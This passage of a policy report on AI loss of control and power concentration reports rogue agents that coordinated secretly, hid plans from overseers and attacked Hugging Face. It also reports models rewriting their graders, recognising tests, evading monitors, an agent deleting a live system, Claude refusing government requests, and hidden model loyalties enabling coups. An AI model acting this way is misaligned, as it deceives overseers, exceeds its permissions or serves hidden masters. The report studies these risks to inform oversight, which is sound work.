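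OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators found that the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. One agent's written reasoning included "We should obey collective". The agent stalled for a while, then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

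OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to the week of the attack. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it, so their account of that week is probably sound. For the rest of the two months, the public has only OpenAI's own, less detailed report.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Greenblatt found that its analysis often left out key details or was wrong and overconfident. Wijk called the model very credulous, because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The team didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident of noticing if it had.

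Many researchers hope AI will eventually do much of the work of keeping AI under control. In this early trial, AI made an otherwise infeasible investigation possible, but people still had to catch its mistakes. Greenblatt expects future investigations to be harder, because investigators may have good reason to suspect the AI tools of sabotage.

### What the research can show so far

The main technique in alignment research is to score a model's behaviour and train it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This has made models much more useful, but it reinforces whatever scores well, which isn't always what the developer wanted. When a model exploits this difference, it is called reward hacking.

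*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that scored them, although nobody had trained them to do that. It happened less than 1% of the time on new tasks, but further training didn't eliminate it.

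More training may even make the problem worse. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on this question and found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as this kind of training goes on (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The July agents' interest in the marking system fits that finding, but only someone with access to OpenAI's training records could establish whether training caused that interest.

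Evaluation means putting a model in a constructed situation and watching what it does. A test can prove that a model is capable of bad behaviour, but not that it will behave well elsewhere. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic warned in November that tests with a single prompt may miss behaviour that appears only as a conversation develops (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that this awareness affects behaviour.

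Interpretability researchers try to get around this by looking for patterns inside the model that correspond to a particular idea, such as being tested. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see what changes. Finding a pattern linked to deception is a good reason to stop and investigate, but finding none doesn't show that the model is honest, because the tools may have missed something. Interpretability is therefore more useful for debugging a model than for certifying it as safe. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use it inside OpenAI to monitor training runs and track down unwanted behaviour.

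Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its actions and its written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which helped investigators reconstruct the July attack. Monitoring is the most practical of these methods because a company can stop an agent as soon as its reasoning looks wrong. This only works if the written reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model does. David Rein of METR wrote that the July agents had developed their own dialect, which is a bad sign. Someone also has to be watching, and nobody at OpenAI noticed in time.

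OpenAI has since tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. On 30 November it proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects monitorability and alignment to be the limits on progress in the immediate future, according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*.

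### Arguing about different kinds of loss of control

People who have studied the evidence disagree sharply about how worried to be. Cotra wrote that the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the incidents of six months earlier. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Two months later, Uuk and colleagues called the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible".

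Their review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three reviewers independently asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. A study that clearly failed any of these tests counted as speculative.

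Six of the eight properties came out as weakly plausible. Situational awareness, a model's ability to understand its own circumstances, was weakly implausible. The evidence on self-copying was speculative because the two available studies had conflicting results. No study gave strong evidence that its results would hold in real use.

Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The ratings are low because the studies have weaknesses, not because they showed the models to be safe. The reviewers found no strong evidence even though they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. But they looked only at studies found by August 2025, so the models are more than a year out of date.

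Unlike in those studies, the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked a real company, and no researcher had scripted a scenario to tempt them. This is much better evidence of reward hacking and deception than a laboratory scenario about a model facing shutdown. It is weaker evidence of self-preservation, since at least one agent gave up its own success for the group. The review's doubts about situational awareness also look out of date, given Apollo Research and OpenAI's findings on models that recognise tests.

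Even so, much of the disagreement remains, because people use "loss of control" for very different things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, divide it into three degrees according to how much harm it does and how hard that harm is to stop:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
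- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

They place the line between deviation and bounded loss of control roughly where the US government starts to treat an event as a national-level risk. By that standard, the Hugging Face incident was probably a deviation. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage in December 2025 that was probably one too. An Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which took a service down for 13 hours.

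The same scale helps compare other claims. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet.

| Source | What it concerns | Likely degree |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | 80 alleged incidents at OpenAI | Deviation, going by the known harm at Hugging Face |
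| Bollinger and colleagues | Systems outside human control with catastrophic results; none confirmed by June 2026 | Bounded or strict |
| Uuk and colleagues | Systems that seek power and resist correction | Severe bounded or strict |
| Cotra | How close the July incident came to an AI takeover | A deviation as a warning of strict |

So one can consistently believe that deviations are common, that nobody has yet seen a catastrophe, and that the evidence about how deviations might lead to one is weak. An important limitation of the scale is that it measures the harm an event did, which may depend on luck. Agents that hide their plans from their developer deserve more attention than a harmless software fault, even if both cost the same to clean up. The scale also leaves out the gradual loss of human influence, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain to place on it.

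Different degrees of loss of control also call for different policies. Deviations happen often enough that governments can learn from them, so collecting incident reports makes sense. Nobody can learn by trial and error from a strict loss of control, so policies against it have to rely on research, argument and a willingness to stop early.

### Precautions, incident reports and public money

Some useful precautions don't need new science. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where an agent works, what tools it has and what it may do with them. For example, an agent that fixes bugs in a system shouldn't have permission to delete it. A law could require such limits now for power grids or military systems. These limits would have prevented the Amazon outage, but they are less reliable against a system like the one in July, which got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal. Companies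 will also be tempted to give agents wider permissions as the agents become more useful.

Incident reporting is the next easiest step. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US Congress, complained after the July attack that reporting was still voluntary, and he is backing a bill on oversight. METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

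Voluntary reporting puts open companies at a disadvantage, because what they disclose gives prosecutors and competitors more to use against them, while secretive companies look safe. Making reports compulsory reduces this disadvantage. It still won't reveal incidents that the developer never noticed, and no report will help after an irreversible catastrophe.

Bollinger and colleagues would add monitoring that doesn't depend on developers, by collecting conversations that users publish and watching for unexpected connections between AI systems and outside servers. One such project, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has recorded hundreds of incidents of concerning behaviour. Public methods can't detect loss of control reliably or in real time, since much of the best evidence is in companies' private logs, but they give outsiders some way to check what a developer reports.

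This work needs funding from outside the AI industry, which Bollinger and colleagues consider the most valuable structural change available. AI companies do fund safety research, and Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. But AI companies favour work that helps their own products, and they control which results are published. Public money could pay for realistic test environments, replications of companies' experiments, and research that might conclude that a profitable system is unsafe. It can't buy access to unreleased models, so someone also has to examine those from inside the company.

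### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within an AI company and can follow a model through training and internal use. This improves on testing at release, which would have come too late for the July agents. In September, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, has collected the terms.

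| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
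| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

All four projects are worth doing, but the assessors have much less access than an employee would. METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

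OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows assessors to ask to speak to other employees and provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. These are reasonable features of a pilot, but, as thezvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which is a basic job for an outside auditor.

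Companies and evaluators have also argued about publication. In early October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this isn't true of all its talks. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it only removes confidential information. Removing it can still seriously restrict a report, because details that a competitor would want, such as how a model was trained, may also explain the model's behaviour.

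Apollo Research negotiated terms that stop OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and that let Apollo tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions. Every contract between an AI developer and an outside evaluator should include a similar clause, since readers can't tell how much to discount a report unless they know what is missing from it.

Independence is a harder problem, because the company usually chooses its evaluator and often pays it. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic already had a commercial partnership with Accenture and will fund the work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Paying evaluators from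 a public fund and having a public body assign them would solve most of this problem.

### Safety cases and the power to refuse

Embedded evaluators can find a problem but can't make anyone act on it. Somebody also needs a standard for deciding whether a system may go ahead, and the authority to stop it if it doesn't meet the standard.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. They suit a field with no agreed safety test, because the developer must explain why its evidence is sufficient and critics can challenge each step. OpenAI already writes safety cases, and its new assessments are meant to complement them. Altman came close to endorsing a legal requirement for them at the United Nations in September, when he said that nobody should train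 an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

The project at Apollo Research shows roughly what such a case would contain. The team will examine four claims about subversion, which here means covert work against a developer's safeguards:

- Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
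- Demanding tests don't elicit it.
- The model hasn't attempted it during internal use.
- Overseers could detect the reasoning behind it.

A good test record means little if the model can recognise a test, and so does a clean record in internal use if the developer wouldn't have noticed an attempt, as OpenAI didn't for two months. Much of the argument therefore depends on monitorability, and a developer that can no longer follow its model's reasoning can no longer support most of it. This is a good reason to make monitorability an early condition for further development, as OpenAI suggests.

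A safety case can also become a formality, because a developer will pick evidence that supports the conclusion it wants and an official may know too little to object. Independent evaluators should therefore have a chance to argue against the safety case in writing. The final decision should then be made by someone who has the power to refuse approval and doesn't profit from granting it.

That power has to cover training and internal use as well as release. OpenAI paused some of its own training in September, and members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would allow for shutting down dangerous models. An emergency shutdown is better than nothing, but it relies on somebody recognising the danger in time, and a system that can copy itself may be running in several places by then.

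The most important design choice is whether the regulator must prove that a system is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe enough. A regulator will rarely be able to prove danger, since Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. If the developer has to show safety, missing evidence becomes a reason not to go ahead. That rule will sometimes block a harmless system and delay its benefits. These drawbacks are worth accepting for the few most capable models, but they would be hard to justify for thousands of ordinary ones.

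Even very good research wouldn't remove the need for this authority. Stix and colleagues argue that a perfectly aligned system could still malfunction, which could do great harm if the system had wide permissions in critical places. They recommend emergency response plans even if researchers solve alignment. They also claim that society is very likely to face a serious threat eventually, but this is a theoretical argument and they give no probabilities. The recommendation doesn't depend on that claim, because response plans cost little compared with the damage they might limit.

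### Can research work without binding rules?

Critics of relying on research usually object that companies under competitive pressure will ignore it, and there is some evidence for this. Leading companies kept releasing more advanced models in the autumn of 2026 despite their own public calls to slow down. OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that laboratories can't address the risks alone and calls for common safety standards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

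Dario Amodei has long hoped that competition can instead spread responsible practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company attracts staff and customers by adopting a responsible practice, which pushes its competitors to follow. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

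Embedded evaluation is a fair test of this theory. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within days, which suggests that the pressure is real. But two months later, it offered assessors much less than Altman had promised. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators before it fired him, accused the company of quietly walking back the promise. Competition seems to have pushed OpenAI to promise embedded evaluation, but not to deliver all that it promised. Amodei now wants legislation that covers risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, among other things.

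People who doubt that rules would help are also right that a law can't enforce a standard nobody can state. If a statute requires developers to keep their models under control, but the only available tests don't predict behaviour in real use, a company can pass those tests and still be dangerous. Worse, it can cite its compliance after something goes wrong. OpenAI suggests basing capability thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it treats as a rough equivalent of IQ. A regulator could use such a threshold to decide when to examine a model more closely, but not to determine whether anyone could control it.

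This reply works against rules about outcomes, but not against rules about evidence and access, where compliance is easy to check. For example, it is easy to check whether a developer reported an incident within the deadline and whether an evaluator could speak to any employee in private. Lawmakers can write such rules today, which would produce much of the information that researchers need to develop better tests. Lawmakers can then add technical requirements, starting with monitoring, as methods are shown to work.

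The hard part is deciding whether a safety case is good enough. OpenAI accepts that applying shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". With current methods, a company making an honest safety case for a much more capable model would have to admit that nobody can show how the model will behave outside the tests. A company in a race has strong reasons to go ahead anyway, so the decision shouldn't be left to the company.

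## Which policies reduce concentration of power?

An AI system that nobody could steal and that always obeyed its operator would still help that operator take over a country. Preventing this takes laws and institutions that restrain the operator, because security and safety research mostly protect the operator's control over the system.

The laws that would help depend on how power builds up. A leader or company could seize it suddenly, a company could come to dominate a market, or citizens could slowly lose influence as governments and employers stop needing their work. No single law covers all of these, since a country with perfectly competitive markets could still suffer a coup.

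### How AI could make a coup easier

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet commandos refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance to a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power without that cooperation.

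One way to concentrate power is to replace soldiers, police officers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to a single leader. People in these jobs have consciences, families and careers to think about, and a leader who goes too far risks losing their support. AI systems that answered only to the leader would remove that risk. A head of state is in the best position to do this because they already command the army and the civil service.

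Hidden loyalties are more useful to somebody inside an AI company. An executive or engineer could train a model that serves a particular person but appears normal to everyone else. The army might then buy the model in good faith and put it in charge of drones. If AI systems help build their successors, a model could also pass its hidden loyalty on to later models.

The third way is exclusive access to the best systems. Companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. If one of these models were far better than anything available outside the company, a few people could have the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists and hackers while their opponents had none.

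Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest different checks for each of these:

- To prevent loyalty to one person, developers and governments would require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Armed forces would buy from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough military AI to seize power.
- To prevent hidden loyalties, experts would audit models, and companies would have security strong enough to stop even their own senior executives from tampering with a model.
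- To prevent exclusive access, developers would disclose what their best models can do and share those capabilities with several independent bodies.

The security proposal is the most unusual, because ordinary security assumes that the owner is trustworthy. A company could require several people from separate departments to approve any change to how it trains a model. But a chief executive can usually fire all of them, so it would be safer to also require approval from someone outside the company.

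All of this is a forecast, since nobody is known to have carried out a coup with AI. It is well established that coups often fail without cooperation, but much less certain that AI will become good enough to replace most of the people in a security force, or that leaders will trust it to.

People plotting an AI-enabled coup would have good reason to hesitate. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, they would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, so a coup attempt could lead to loss of control even if the plotters failed.

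### An unlawful order to an automated force

Suppose a president loses an election and orders 5,000 armed drones to surround the parliament and stop its members from meeting. The drones and the software that coordinates them work perfectly.

If the software has no legal duty to refuse, it checks that the order comes from the president and sends the drones. A court declares the order illegal that evening, but the software doesn't take instructions from courts, and the police would have to fight the drones to enforce the ruling. Better security makes this worse because it keeps out anyone who might have stopped the drones by hacking them. Better alignment does too, because a less obedient system might have failed to carry out the order.

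Now suppose the law requires the software to refuse any order to use force inside the country, and to stop if a court tells it to. The software rejects the president's order, records it and notifies parliament and the courts. The president could still tell engineers to remove the rule. But if the law also requires a judge to approve such a change, the engineers would have to break the law too. The coup would then depend on people who may refuse, as it did before automation. Even a one-day delay might give parliament enough time to meet and confirm the election result.

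This duty has several weak points. The president could declare an emergency that makes the order lawful, appoint a compliant judge, or use an older force that doesn't have the software. In a real war, an enemy might forge a court order to ground the drones. After a disputed election, two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and software shouldn't choose between them.

The duty is much safer if it only requires the system to do nothing, because a drone that stays on the ground can't overthrow anyone. If software had the wider job of defending the constitution, it would have to decide for itself when to use force against a government, which would create a serious risk of loss of control.

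### Limits on weapons and surveillance

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a similar duty for fully autonomous weapons, and especially for the systems that coordinate them. He wants these to respond to courts, legislatures and senior officers instead of blindly following orders. Judges or a legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate oversight. Using both safeguards would be best, because a commander might cut the connection to the off switch or have the system retrained, but would find it harder to do both unnoticed.

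He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, but accepts that a country may need them against a foreign invader. Engineers could build this ban into software much more easily than a general duty to obey the law, because the software would mainly need to detect its location. The US military already faces some limits on operating at home, but the Insurrection Act lets a president deploy troops there under certain conditions. A ban on autonomous weapons should not include a similar exception, because a president planning a coup would use it.

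To limit surveillance, Amodei wants to close what he calls the data broker loophole. US agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk. This was less dangerous when people had to do the analysis, but AI could combine millions of records to work out the political views, health and friendships of almost everyone in the country.

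Amodei also proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in their case. For example, a small business fighting a tax claim could check the government's reasoning with an equally good model. This would help people who know they are in a dispute with the state, but not those being watched without their knowledge.

Amodei worries about companies as well as governments, and cites the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state. He thinks AI companies need more internal separation of power than most businesses. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission, but he says the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

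Amodei also proposes regulation, but his mandatory tests cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Testers wouldn't have to look for hidden loyalties or check who can give the model orders, which is an important gap. Amodei has a good reason to keep the list short. He wants to stop governments from blocking a model for political reasons, and a vague test for "concentration of power" would make that easy. But an audit for hidden loyalties is specific enough to add without creating that problem.

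### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Two of these issues were already central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025, and that September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

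The department argued that commanders must be able to rely on a model to perform lawful tasks. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. A later disagreement about a sensitive military operation overseas added to officials' doubts. The department's position also has a democratic argument in its favor, which is that voters choose the government but not Anthropic's directors, and a company that can block a lawful operation for good reasons could also block one for bad reasons.

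Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. It also claimed the government was retaliating against it for its views. Because the department had acted under two different laws, Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
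|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems | Any person able to disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Ruling | August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses that the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority didn't doubt the company's intentions, but said that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, ABC News' *Federal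 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied in November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

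The outcome matters for the checks against coups as well as for Anthropic. Buying from several suppliers makes a coup harder only if some of them are willing to refuse. Fewer will refuse if they can lose both their own contract and their sales to other defence contractors. The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from selling to the rest of the federal government, but the penalty is still large enough to discourage a smaller company.

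Even so, a supplier's terms of use are a poor substitute for law. The department can switch to a competitor with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic can change its own terms at any time. If Congress banned the bulk purchase of Americans' data and the domestic use of autonomous weapons, "all lawful uses" would exclude much of what worries Anthropic, whichever company supplied the model. The two sides would still disagree about autonomous weapons on foreign battlefields, but that disagreement is partly about whether the models are reliable, and tests could help settle that question.

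### When one company dominates

A company could become too powerful without controlling weapons. If most businesses and government offices depended on its models, it could raise prices, favour its allies or threaten to withdraw its services. Investors have already put a lot of money into the AI industry. Technology-related stocks make up 32% of a leading index of the world's shares, according to IMD's *From the J Curve to the L Curve* (2026), though many of these companies don't develop AI.

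Competition law is the traditional remedy, but it mostly punishes companies for abusing a dominant position or gaining one unfairly. A company that becomes dominant because its model is better may not have broken any rule. Competition cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. An AI company could gain and use a decisive advantage in much less time.

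Competition authorities can act faster when one company wants to buy another, because they can block the deal before it happens. For example, they could stop a dominant chip designer or cloud provider from buying a leading AI developer. Lawmakers could also require cloud providers that train their own models to sell compute to rivals on equal terms. Such rules don't require anyone to prove that a company has already abused its power.

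A government could also pay for compute and offer it to universities and small companies. This probably wouldn't create a serious competitor, because training a leading model is so expensive. But it could let independent researchers run large models and check companies' claims about them.

Open-weight models do more to limit market power at the moment. Because they follow closely behind the best closed models, a company that charges too much will lose customers to them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that can do a skilled job for $20,000 a year. At that price, a company can afford to replace an employee, but most individuals can't afford to use the system. Cheap open models would make such a system affordable for both. But they also make misuse easier, and they would offer less protection if one company's AI began to improve itself so quickly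 that open models couldn't keep up.

Competition between companies does not limit the power of the state. If five companies compete to sell drones to a president, the drones may be better and cheaper, but the president still commands all the drones.

Governments can also leave a company in place and share out its profits. Drago and Laine suggest a sovereign wealth fund (a public investment fund) that would own stakes in highly automated companies and pay part of the returns directly to citizens. Amodei suggests giving people capital accounts or funding a universal basic income through taxes on such companies or on capital gains.

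A payment gives people money but no say in what the company does, and a government can cut it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A payment guaranteed by the constitution would be harder to cut. Voting shares would also give citizens some control, provided that citizens, rather than the government, decide how to vote. Outright state ownership would give the government both the profits and the AI systems, which a country worried about a coup should avoid.

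### When governments stop needing workers

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments working in people's interests.

In the US, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of the income they now spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. People might remain comfortable while gradually losing influence over an economy that mostly serves AI systems. At worst, they might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems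 used those resources more profitably.

The state could change for similar reasons. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might likewise have little to lose by neglecting schools or ignoring strikes. It could use AI surveillance to prevent protests before they started. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to write and interpret laws that few voters could understand.

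Drago and Laine call the same problem the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that affects some oil states. They worry mainly that powerful people will no longer have a reason to invest in everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think power could also pass to AI systems without anyone planning it, as companies and governments try to stay competitive by handing over more decisions to AI.

Income support would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it could make the political problem worse. If citizens lived on government payments instead of paying taxes, the government would no longer depend on them for revenue and could threaten to cut off its critics' income. Income support should therefore be automatic and universal, so that no official can decide who gets it. This would make it harder to use against critics, but it wouldn't restore the leverage people had as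 workers.

Keeping people in work seems more promising. Amodei proposes tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, grants for retraining, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. He presents these mainly as a way to buy time, which is reasonable, but they would do less to preserve workers' bargaining power. An employer who keeps staff only to get a tax break doesn't really need them, so a strike wouldn't be much of a threat.

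For this reason, Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them. In April 2025, they estimated that AI would need almost seven years to reliably complete software tasks that take a person a month. That now looks too long, because METR reported in January 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months on the longer trend. If the faster rate continued, AI would need about three years instead of seven.

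Drago and Laine also propose to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Lawmakers could pass this ban now with almost no disruption, because no company yet depends on AI systems doing either. However, it wouldn't stop human directors from approving whatever their AI recommended. Drago and Laine's proposal for faster courts and legislatures may be more useful, because a government that uses AI could carry out a policy long before a judge had time to hear a challenge to it.

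Kulveit and colleagues would add mandatory human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them, and countries without limits may grow faster than those with them. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

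There are good reasons to doubt that people who lose their economic value will also lose their political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work but have great influence in many democracies because they vote. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among people whose work the state depends on, so neither example shows what would happen if almost nobody's labour mattered.

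*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption could well be wrong, since companies might invest less in AI if their customers were losing their incomes. But people's influence could still decline, only more slowly, and Norway's example suggests that strong institutions protect people best if they exist before the money arrives. Most of the democratic reforms that Drago and Laine recommend, such as campaign finance reform and stronger anti-corruption laws, would be worthwhile even if AI progress stalled.

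### What audits and logs can add

Technical measures can help people find out when somebody is breaking the rules, though they can't settle who should hold power. An audit for hidden loyalties might start by checking the training data and code for anything that rewards the model for favouring a particular person. Auditors would then give the model pairs of requests that differ only in who benefits. For example, they could ask it to help investigate corruption by one minister and then by another, and see whether it gives more thorough help in one case.

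The audit could miss the loyalty if it appears only after a secret phrase or in a situation the auditors don't think of. Auditors therefore need the training records as well as the finished model, which is more access than AI companies have usually given outsiders. They also need to confirm that the army installs the model they examined, because somebody could change it after the audit.

Logs of government AI use help more against slower abuses. A log could record who gave each instruction, what the system did and which law authorised it. If a police force began searching for information about opposition politicians, an inspector could see it in the log. The inspector should work for the legislature or the courts, since a leader who controls the log can have it changed. Somebody also has to read the logs in time, and nobody did before the Hugging Face incident.

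Many of these logs would be secret, so the public couldn't check them. Drago and Laine suggest that AI auditors could eventually examine confidential records and report only whether they comply with a rule. This might let a government prove that it isn't spying on its opponents without revealing its real investigations. People would also have to trust the auditing model, which would itself need an audit for hidden loyalties.

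Kulveit and colleagues want governments to collect statistics on gradual disempowerment, such as how many major corporate decisions are made primarily by AI and how much courts and security forces rely on it. Collecting these statistics wouldn't prevent disempowerment by itself, but voters could learn from them that they were losing influence while they still had enough to respond.

### Would people in power limit themselves?

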